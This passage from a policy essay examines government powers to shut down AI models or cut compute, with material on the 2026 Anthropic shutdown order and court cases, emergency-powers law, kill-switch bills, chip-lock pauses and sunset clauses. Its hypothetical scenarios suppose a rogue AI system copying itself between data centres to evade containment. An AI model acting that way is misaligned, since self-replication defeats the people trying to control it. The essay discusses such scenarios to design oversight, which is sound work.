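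The public evidence gives reason to suspect that the order was a pretext, but not enough to establish it. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. However, Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, and the warning came from Amazon rather than the Pentagon. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that nearly all the public information is second-hand, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the dispute. If the officials had good reasons, a published finding would have protected them too.

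The order cut off foreign customers overnight. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that these customers should not read the order as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally, whether or not the concern behind it was justified. But they had no say in the decision, and neither they nor their governments had done anything to prompt it.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

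The earlier dispute left much better evidence because a court obtained the government's records. From autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the models without restrictions. Making both threats makes sense only if the aim was to change Anthropic's mind, because the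 first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum that an official produced after two of the three contested actions.

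On 27 August, six months after the deadline, the court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any comparable AI model. The judge stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

An appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court first refused to suspend that designation, after comparing the risk of financial harm to one company with the risk of interfering in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models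 was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the ruling still stood, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The two courts differed over how far to trust the government's judgement of the risk that a company could influence a model used by the military, but they may not disagree about the facts. The California judge found that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military was running it, but a company can still influence a model before delivery. A company facing a shutdown order could expect the same uncertainty about how a court would rule, and would have much less time to survive it.

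### Tariffs and states of emergency

A dispute over tariffs shows how far officials can stretch a vague emergency law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president regulate imports after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents had used it mainly for sanctions. In 2025 Trump became the first to use it for tariffs, citing drug trafficking, migration and decades-old trade deficits.

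The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them during the appeals. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. By then, importers had paid well over $100 billion. The same day, Trump announced replacement tariffs under another statute.

The justices decided what the law allowed, and did not rule on whether the emergencies were genuine. Judges are generally more willing to enforce limits on what officials may do in an emergency than to overrule a president who says there is one. A shutdown law that carefully lists the permitted actions will therefore hold up better in court than one that relies on a demanding definition of danger.

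In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied general states of emergency in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. If 4 percent of democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, for example, 7 percent would do so during an emergency.

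The emergency powers may not have caused the decline. Wars and economic crises lead governments to declare emergencies and can also damage democracy directly. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step, and might find another way if that option were unavailable. Researchers can adjust for the severity of a crisis, but a leader's intentions are much harder to measure.

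In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared the emergency provisions that about nine in ten constitutions contain. They found that the more power a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity, although they had expected the provisions to help governments cope with such disasters. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where it was easier for governments to declare an emergency.

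Their results have the same weakness, since countries that give their leaders sweeping emergency powers may also have worse hospitals or less honest officials. A power to shut down AI models is also much narrower than a state of emergency, which may let a government ban protests or detain people without trial. We cannot infer from these studies how often officials would misuse a shutdown power. But the studies suggest that the conditions for declaring an emergency matter, and that extra power does not necessarily save lives.

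### The case against any federal shutdown power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute would rather have no mandated kill switch. His first concern, in an interview with Reason, is free speech. People use AI models to find information and write, so whoever can switch off a model has some control over what they read and say. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of this concern and partly because central control would have created a single point of failure.

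Thierer also doubts that the power would work. He considers it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a real intrusion, and much more likely that it would use the law in the wrong way. Companies might also do only what the law requires, when they would otherwise compete to be safer.

The argument is stronger because a true AI emergency might happen once in several decades, or never, while every administration could threaten to shut down a company at any time. Even if most officials were honest, they would hold the power almost entirely at times when it could only be misused. After the June order, the R Street Institute asked whether the government now had a kill switch for American laboratories every time somebody reported a vulnerability.

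Without a shutdown law, officials can still improvise with other powers. In June they used export controls against Anthropic. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article in Transformer, called these controls the "least answerable instrument" available. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

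A dedicated law could have set stricter conditions for ordering a shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security probably could not have ordered the one in June. The Act's list of incidents does not include a jailbreak that researchers find while testing a model, and Fable, like GPT-5.6 Sol in July, was probably too new to meet the revenue threshold.

But the U.S. House of Representatives bill does not say that its procedure is the only one. If it had been law in June, Lutnick could have sent the same letter. To prevent this, Congress would need to add a provision barring officials from using export or procurement law to shut down a model for American users.

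Thierer's side also argues that an ill-suited law restrains officials because a court may overturn what they do under it. The administration had good reason to settle with Anthropic within three weeks, since a judge might have thrown out the order, and a clear statute would have removed that worry. This is a fair point about long shutdowns, but the threat of a lawsuit did not keep the models running for even one evening. A company that can be ruined in a month needs protection that works within days, and that is easier to write into a new statute than to get from an old one.

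### Whether the safeguards would work

#### The American bill

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials before an order. This may catch an honest mistake, because another department may know that the supposed attack was a routine test. It offers little protection against a pretext, because the president appoints all three officials and can dismiss them. In June, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director all took part in the discussions, and nobody outside the administration had to agree.

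The Secretary must also report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. The report must cover the finding, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The bill does not require the Secretary to include the evidence, publish the report or give the company written reasons.

The company's 48-hour petition goes to the person who gave the order, and the company might have to prepare it without knowing what it is accused of. Keeping the order in force while the petition is pending makes sense in a real emergency, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running just by filing one. Treating five days without an answer as a refusal at least prevents the Secretary from stalling.

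Court review is the only independent check. The company must apply to the federal appeals court in Washington by a deadline, but the judges have no deadline for deciding. They could suspend the order during their review, but the same court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation and then took until late September to decide that case. A shutdown that long would do most companies more damage than they could bear, even if they won.

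Only the company can use this procedure, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may prefer to negotiate. Customers also lose the service, and they have less to fear from going to court. The lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes came from a customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada that sued on 23 June. Lawmakers should therefore let customers challenge an order.

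#### The British amendment

Sobel's amendment is better on publicity. The minister's seven-day report to Parliament would have to give the reasons for a shutdown, and the minister would have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. A minister with a weak case would have to defend it in public while people were still paying attention. But the amendment does not provide for a vote, so Parliament could not end the shutdown through this procedure, and a government with a large majority might have little to fear from a debate.

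The High Court remedy applies only when ministers use their enforcement powers, for example by closing a site whose operator has neglected its equipment. The clause does not expressly extend the remedy to the main power, which is to order a shutdown in an emergency. An operator could still ask for ordinary judicial review of a shutdown, but the amendment does not provide for compensation in that case. Yet a careful operator whose data centre closes because of somebody else's AI system deserves compensation more than one that broke the rules.

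#### Signatures from several bodies

Buterin's soft pause guards against selective use better than either legal text, because the three signing bodies could not switch off one company's chips and leave its rival's running. An official with a grudge against one developer would also have to stop the chips in their own country.

Any one body can stop every chip by refusing to sign, so it could use that threat to demand money or political concessions from the whole world. A stop could instead require two of the bodies, or all three, to agree.

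The right choice depends on how often the bodies act wrongly and how often they recognise danger. Suppose each body has a 2 percent chance of trying to stop the chips without good reason in any year, and an 80 percent chance of recognising a real emergency, and that they judge independently.

| Bodies needed to stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful stop within ten years | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
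|---|---|---|
| Any one, as Buterin proposes | 45% | 99% |
| Two of three | 1.2% | 90% |
| All three | Less than 0.01% | 51% |

On these invented figures, requiring two bodies to agree reduces protection in a real emergency by about nine percentage points and almost eliminates wrongful stops. Buterin's rule would still be preferable if the danger were extinction and a wrongful stop lasted only a week. The advantage of requiring two bodies to agree would also shrink if the same governments controlled several of them, because their decisions would not be independent.

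#### Outside evidence and a record of threats

Neither law requires anyone outside the government to check the facts before a long shutdown. A proposal in War on the Rocks would put the burden of proof on the government and require an independently validated finding for any restriction to continue. In June, an outside team could have tried Amazon's prompts on other companies' public models and reported within a day or two. Officials could still have acted on the Friday evening, but by the following week they would have had to explain why they were keeping Fable offline for something Haiku could do.

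The team would need a standard for judging what it found, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. These criteria are sensible, and a low score for added ability would have counted heavily against the June order. Since the companies benefit from low scores, a public body should set the score that justifies a shutdown.

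None of these safeguards applies when a company gives in to a private threat. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a request, so there was no order to report, validate or appeal. Lawmakers could require officials to record every request to delay or withdraw a model, along with the reason, and to give the record to a congressional committee within a few days. Writing this down would take an official with a genuine concern very little time.

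## The risk that the power becomes permanent

An official who orders a shutdown for good reasons may still keep it in force too long. The public would blame that official for any accident in the week after the restart, but would hardly notice if the restart came a month late. This can lead to entrenchment, in which an emergency power or the institutions built for it remain after the power is no longer justified.

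### The order, the power and the machinery

Cutting compute would require an order, a law that allows the order, and machinery to carry it out, such as registers of chips, monitoring equipment in data centres and remote locks. These three can end at different times. An official can lift the order quickly, but repealing the law takes a vote. The machinery stays until somebody pays to remove it, and a lock inside a chip lasts as long as the chip.

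National emergencies in the United States sometimes outlive the measures they were meant to support. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists one that President Bush declared in 2003 to protect Iraqi assets. President Obama ended its substantive provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026.

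Administrative systems set up for an emergency can also remain in use after it ends. Britain introduced identity cards and a national register in 1939 as wartime measures. The police were still asking drivers for their cards in December 1950, when Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The judges upheld his conviction because the law was still in force, but they criticised the police for using a wartime register in everyday work. The government abolished the cards in 1952, almost seven years after the war.

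For compute, the machinery is the most worrying of the three. If a government repealed its compute law but left the locks in place, that government, or a later one with worse intentions, could restore the restriction within days.

### The ratchet argument

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of entrenchment in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew. In a war or a depression, people demand that the government do something, and officials take on powers that voters would normally refuse them. Officials also tend to rely on commands, such as conscription and price controls, because higher taxes would make the cost obvious. The public therefore accepts more government intervention than it would if it knew the full cost.

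When the crisis ends, the government gives up many, but not all, of its new powers. By then the new agencies have staff and clients who want them to continue, courts have approved the powers, and people have got used to them. The government ends up smaller than it was at the peak but larger than it would have been on its earlier trend, and it is still at that larger size when the next crisis begins.

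The Trading with the Enemy Act fits this account well. Congress passed it in 1917 for the war with Germany, but President Roosevelt used it in peacetime in 1933 to close the banks. In 1977 Congress moved its peacetime powers into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which President Trump used to impose tariffs until the Supreme Court stopped him in 2026.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reply in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that supporters of the ratchet lack a convincing explanation of why powers would grow in a crisis but not shrink afterwards. Voters who accept a power because they are frightened can reject it when they calm down, and judges who defer to the government in wartime can stop deferring in peacetime. If a power survives, that may be because people learned during the crisis that it was useful. American civil liberties are also stronger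 than they were a century ago, which would be odd if every emergency had permanently removed some of them.

The internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War offers evidence for both sides. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944. Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale, recounts in *The Emergency Constitution* how opinion then turned against it. President Ford symbolically rescinded the internment order in 1976, Congress compensated the survivors in 1988, and by then hardly any constitutional scholar defended the ruling. The correction took more than forty years, and Ackerman thinks such a delay is tolerable only if serious emergencies come once or twice in a lifetime.

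Machinery for restricting compute could supply the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule say is missing. Suppose the locks and registers cost 30 units to build, each cut in compute costs another 50, and a cut would prevent a loss of 400 if the danger is real. Before the machinery exists, a cut is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds 80 ÷ 400, or 20 percent. Once it exists, the threshold falls to 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5 percent. Weaker evidence is therefore enough to justify a second cut, even if nobody has panicked or acted in bad faith.

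Posner and Vermeule could fairly call this a gain in efficiency rather than an abuse, since a restriction that has become easier to impose is worth using more often. But it would also be easier for careless officials to impose. Ackerman has the same worry about emergency laws in general, that once they exist, officials will use them for moderate crises that ordinary law could handle.

### The National Emergencies Act

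The United States has been in a state of emergency continuously since November 1979 (Little, 2025), although Congress had tried to prevent this. In 1973, Little writes, a Senate committee found that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including the one Roosevelt had declared over the banks forty years earlier. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set rules for new ones. The president must give public notice, an emergency expires after a year by default, and Congress has a procedure for overturning it (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

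The one-year limit has had little effect, because the president can renew an emergency by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's list, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows 44 emergencies renewed in the previous twelve months. Twelve of them were at least twenty years old. The Preamble puts the total number in force at 48, which is slightly higher because an emergency in its first year needs no renewal.

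The oldest emergency still in force concerns Iran. President Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025) justifies the November 2025 renewal on the grounds that relations had not returned to normal and that the January 1981 agreements, which freed the hostages, were still being implemented. Carrying out the settlement of the crisis has therefore become a reason for continuing the emergency.

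A second emergency over Iran, dating from 1995, runs alongside the first. The president's notice in the Federal Register (2026) renewed it in March and described the two emergencies as distinct. The 1995 emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, according to the Brennan Center, but it then continued as before.

Congress has ended only one of the 89 emergencies on the list, the one for COVID-19, in April 2023. The original Act let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that didn't need the president's consent. The Supreme Court ruled out such resolutions in 1983, and Congress has since needed one that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. A president can therefore keep an emergency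 going with the support of only 34 senators. Members also have little to gain from trying to end one, because most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreigners whom few voters want to help.

Some emergencies do end. Presidents have ended about thirty of those on the list, including the one over apartheid South Africa, although some of their orders merely replaced one emergency with another. The emergency over H1N1 influenza apparently lapsed because nobody renewed it. Many of the old emergencies also do no more than freeze the bank accounts of warlords.

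But a declaration gives the president far more than sanctions. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reports that it can unlock about 150 legal powers and that no law defines an emergency. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond's (2026) *One Emergency After Another*). From 1981 to January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies in each four-year term. The Spokesman-Review (2025) found that Trump declared as many in the first month of his second term. Congress could reduce these powers because most of them come from statutes, not the Constitution, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*.

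One of these emergencies has already been extended to AI. Obama declared it in 2015 to freeze the property of foreign hackers. Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI, which called for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but renewed the emergency in March 2026, so a later president could use it for AI again without declaring a new one.

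### Why a pause needs a stated goal

The danger from AI may have no clear end, unlike a war, which can end with a treaty, or an epidemic, which ends when people stop catching the disease. Training methods improve every year, so after a one-year pause the remaining chips could do more than at the start, and the case for restriction might be stronger.

If the danger really has grown, extending the pause is not entrenchment, because the justification still holds. But by then the government has had a year to hold hearings and write a bill, so it should ask the legislature for a permanent limit and let the emergency order lapse.

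A temporary pause should have a goal that an opponent of the pause could check, such as removing every known copy of the system and closing the flaw it used. "Until AI is safe" is not such a goal, because nobody can say what would satisfy it. Setting a checkable goal is harder for Buterin's soft pause, which is meant to give people time to prepare, because another month of preparation will always be useful. Governments could list the preparations in advance, such as securing hospital networks against a known type of attack, and end the pause when they were complete or when its one to two years had run out, whichever came first.

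### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given a strong argument for keeping emergency powers indefinitely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have all been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one more by luck than by care. He suggests that cities would not have survived if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven, and that physicists could not have known in advance that this was impossible.

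A black ball is so dangerous because of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing something that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and among billions of people a few will want to cause destruction. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it leaves this condition. The most general ways out are very effective policing, which could stop a single person in time, and effective global governance. Both would have to exist before the black ball appeared, because there might be no time to build them afterwards.

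Bostrom does not present this as a programme, and he states the main objection himself, which is that the same surveillance and global authority could make a despot impossible to remove. He writes of "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that its builders never intend to use for oppression but that a later ruler could switch on.

The risk of a dangerous invention and the risk of abuse both accumulate over time. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of inventing something that only the machinery could stop, and a 0.5 percent chance each year that a despot takes control of the machinery. Over a century, the chance of such an invention is about 63 percent and the chance of a despot about 39 percent. If governments dismantle the machinery after ten years, the chance of a despot is only about 5 percent, but the world then has no protection against such inventions for the other ninety years.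 These figures show that even a small yearly risk of abuse becomes large if the machinery is permanent, though they are invented and cannot settle which course is better.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a global despotism could last much longer than past ones. Soviet subjects and leaders could see that life was better elsewhere, which weakened their faith in the system. A world government would have no rival for people to compare it with.

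Buterin objects that central authorities are often a source of danger. He cites COVID-19, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research, and notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that it was airborne. He would prefer to distribute defences widely, so that safety does not depend on good people being in charge. But he also accepts that when attack is easier than defence, somebody can pose as a protector and take permanent control. On that view, a society without central controls could still end up under despotism if its defences came too late.

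Chip locks in large data centres are much less intrusive than the surveillance Bostrom describes, since they monitor machines rather than people. That difference shrinks as dangerous models need fewer chips. Inspectors who once had to watch a few hundred buildings would eventually have to watch offices and homes.

### Ending a pause too early

Fear that emergency powers will become permanent can lead governments to lift them too early. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, American cities closed schools, churches and theatres for a few weeks. In a 2007 study of 17 of these cities, Richard Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch found that second waves came only after officials had relaxed the main restrictions.

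A pause on compute would face similar pressure to end early. Companies would lose money every day, and the absence of a disaster would look like evidence that the pause was unnecessary. If a hidden copy of a dangerous system still existed, nobody could cite it as a reason to continue the pause until investigators found it.

The restart might also be more dangerous than the moment before the pause. Suppose that during a one-year pause, chip factories kept working and doubled the world's stock of AI chips, while researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, the slowest yearly rate that Barnett cites. If every chip came back into use on the same day, developers would have six times as much effective computing power as before the pause. Research would probably slow during a pause, so six is likely too high, but even a factor of two or three would be a reason to restart in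 stages.

The harm done by ending a pause too early or too late depends on the kind of emergency. If the pause is meant to contain a system that is still spreading, ending it a week early could undo everything it achieved. If it is meant to give researchers more time, a week either way matters very little. A rule for ending pauses should therefore depend on what the pause is for.

### Sunset clauses and rising majorities

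A sunset clause ends a power or an order on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The strictest version allows no renewal. Ackerman notes that in a crisis the Roman consuls appointed a dictator for a single term of at most six months. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none broke the rule. But an AI pause that nobody could renew would end even if the rogue system was still running.

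Sunset clauses that allow renewal have a mixed record. They force a legislature to decide whether to keep a power, but the majority that originally wanted the power can usually renew it. Israel's legislature can extend its state of emergency for up to a year at a time by a simple majority, and when Ackerman wrote, the emergency had lasted since the country was founded. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 stayed in force through repeated renewals and replacements until Parliament passed a permanent law in 2000. Sunsets worked better in American surveillance law. When a section of the Patriot Act reached its expiry date in 2015, Congress used the occasion to end the bulk collection of phone records, and in 2020 it let the section lapse.

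Ackerman would require a larger majority each time, a rule he calls the "supermajoritarian escalator". The last two columns of the table below apply it to the American Congress.

| Period | Approval needed | Senate votes | House votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | The executive alone | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 51 | 218 |
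| Next two months | 60 percent | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 70 | 305 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 80 | 348 |

A third of one house can keep an emergency in force under the National Emergencies Act, whereas just over a fifth of one house could eventually end it under Ackerman's rule. He expects presidents to use the power with restraint from the beginning, because they will soon need the opposition's votes. Opposition members would also hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency and have immediate access to all the government's documents, because a president might otherwise hide embarrassing facts to win the larger majorities.

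Ackerman's proposal would also prevent a government that lost a vote from declaring a new emergency the next day and starting again at a simple majority. The threshold for a new emergency would come down in the same two-month steps by which it had gone up.

#### A two-month cut in compute

Suppose that on 1 March an AI system starts copying itself between American data centres, and the president orders a 90 percent cut in the country's compute for two months. Congress is in session, so the order lapses on 8 March unless both houses approve it. The president's party, which has 53 senators and 235 representatives, approves the cut without any other votes, and the approval lasts until 8 May.

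If the cut ends on 1 May as planned, it never needs a larger majority for renewal. So for a short pause, Ackerman's rule is no stricter than an ordinary sunset clause, and the opposition's only real protection is its control of the oversight committees.

Suppose investigators report in late April that they have removed most of the copies but need until July to find the rest. To extend the cut past 8 May, the president needs the votes of seven senators and 26 representatives from the other party. They can ask for something in return, such as compensation for hospitals or an exemption for data centres that have passed inspection. If they refuse, the cut ends on 8 May with copies still running. Until 8 July, declaring a new emergency would require a 60 percent vote.

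A soft pause of one to two years would be much harder to sustain. One year would take six votes, three of them with an 80 percent threshold, and two years would take twelve, nine of them with that threshold. If each 80 percent vote had a 90 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, all three would pass about 73 percent of the time and all nine only 39 percent of the time.

Ackerman's rising threshold for renewal is meant to let a minority of legislators end emergency powers. He designed it for terrorism, which he says does not threaten the survival of Western democracies. He was also thinking of people whom the government detains without the usual evidence, a wrong that grows with every month. Those who fear extinction from AI would reject the assumption that survival is not at stake, and they would have good reason not to let 21 senators end a pause while a dangerous system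 was still spreading. One compromise would be to keep the threshold at 60 percent as long as an independent body certified that the pause had not yet met its stated goal, and to let the threshold rise otherwise.

The rule also needs a legislature, and there is no world legislature. In Buterin's scheme, all three signing bodies would have to agree to end a pause, so any one of them could prolong it indefinitely by not signing. To add a sunset clause, governments would have to require the bodies to resume signing on a fixed date unless member states had voted to extend the pause.

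### Human rights law and limits on hardware

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, sets conditions for suspending some of the rights it protects. A public emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must officially proclaim it. The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and may not discriminate on grounds such as race or religion. They may not suspend certain rights, including the right to life and the right not to be tortured. The government must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends.

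The treaty would mostly not apply to a compute cut, because it does not protect property or a company's right to run its chips. But a shutdown that stopped people from publishing or finding information could affect freedom of expression. The treaty's conditions are more useful as a model. The test of strict necessity applies for as long as a measure lasts, so a government would have to reduce a 90 percent cut once a 50 percent cut was enough. A sunset clause, by contrast, leaves the measure at full strength until the last day. The weakness of Article 4 is that it sets no deadline and relies largely on governments to judge their own emergencies.

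Limiting the machinery to industrial hardware restricts how far the power can spread, but not how long it lasts. A lock that exists only in data centre chips cannot switch off anyone's laptop, whatever a future government wants. Buterin is counting on public annoyance to prevent any extension, but if his forecast about laptops is right, in five years an industrial limit will no longer cover today's dangerous models, and officials will have a real safety reason to extend the locks to laptops. The limit would be more likely to hold if changing it required a new law or treaty, and if the locks in older chips expired on a date built into the hardware.

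### Ending an order and restarting

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act has none of these protections. It sets no end date for an order, no conditions for restarting a model and no expiry date for the power itself. The Secretary of Homeland Security would never have to allow a restart.

The bill's deadlines for appeal make this worse. If an order is justified on the first day and the company fixes the fault by the ninetieth, the 48-hour deadline for a petition and the 60-day deadline for going to court will already have passed. The bill provides no other procedure for requesting an end to the order. The company could still ask informally or try a lawsuit under general administrative law, but the Secretary would have no deadline for answering. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it requires each order to state the criteria for lifting it.

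Unlike the American bill, Sobel's British amendment guards against a hasty restart by requiring the data centre's operator to report on the incident and prevent a recurrence before reopening. But the text published by the UK Parliament sets no expiry date for the shutdown either, and it does not say who decides whether the preventive measures are good enough. The fault may also lie in an AI model that belongs to someone else, and an operator that cannot repair the model might stay closed until the model's owner chose to help.

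Perez proposes combining the two approaches. Each order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. It would also state from the start the conditions for restarting the system and who may certify that they have been met. The staged return of Anthropic's models in June and July 2026 roughly followed this course, though no law required it.

An order cutting compute might let a data centre reopen once inspectors had searched it for copies of the rogue system, with the smallest sites reopening first and training runs resuming last. If a vote to extend the cut failed, the remaining sites could reopen on a fixed timetable over several weeks instead of all at once. Buterin's chips could not do this as he describes them, because the signatures that restart one chip restart them all. They would need an extra setting that let every chip run at, say, a quarter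 of its normal speed. This would allow a gradual restart without giving anyone the power to favour one company over another.
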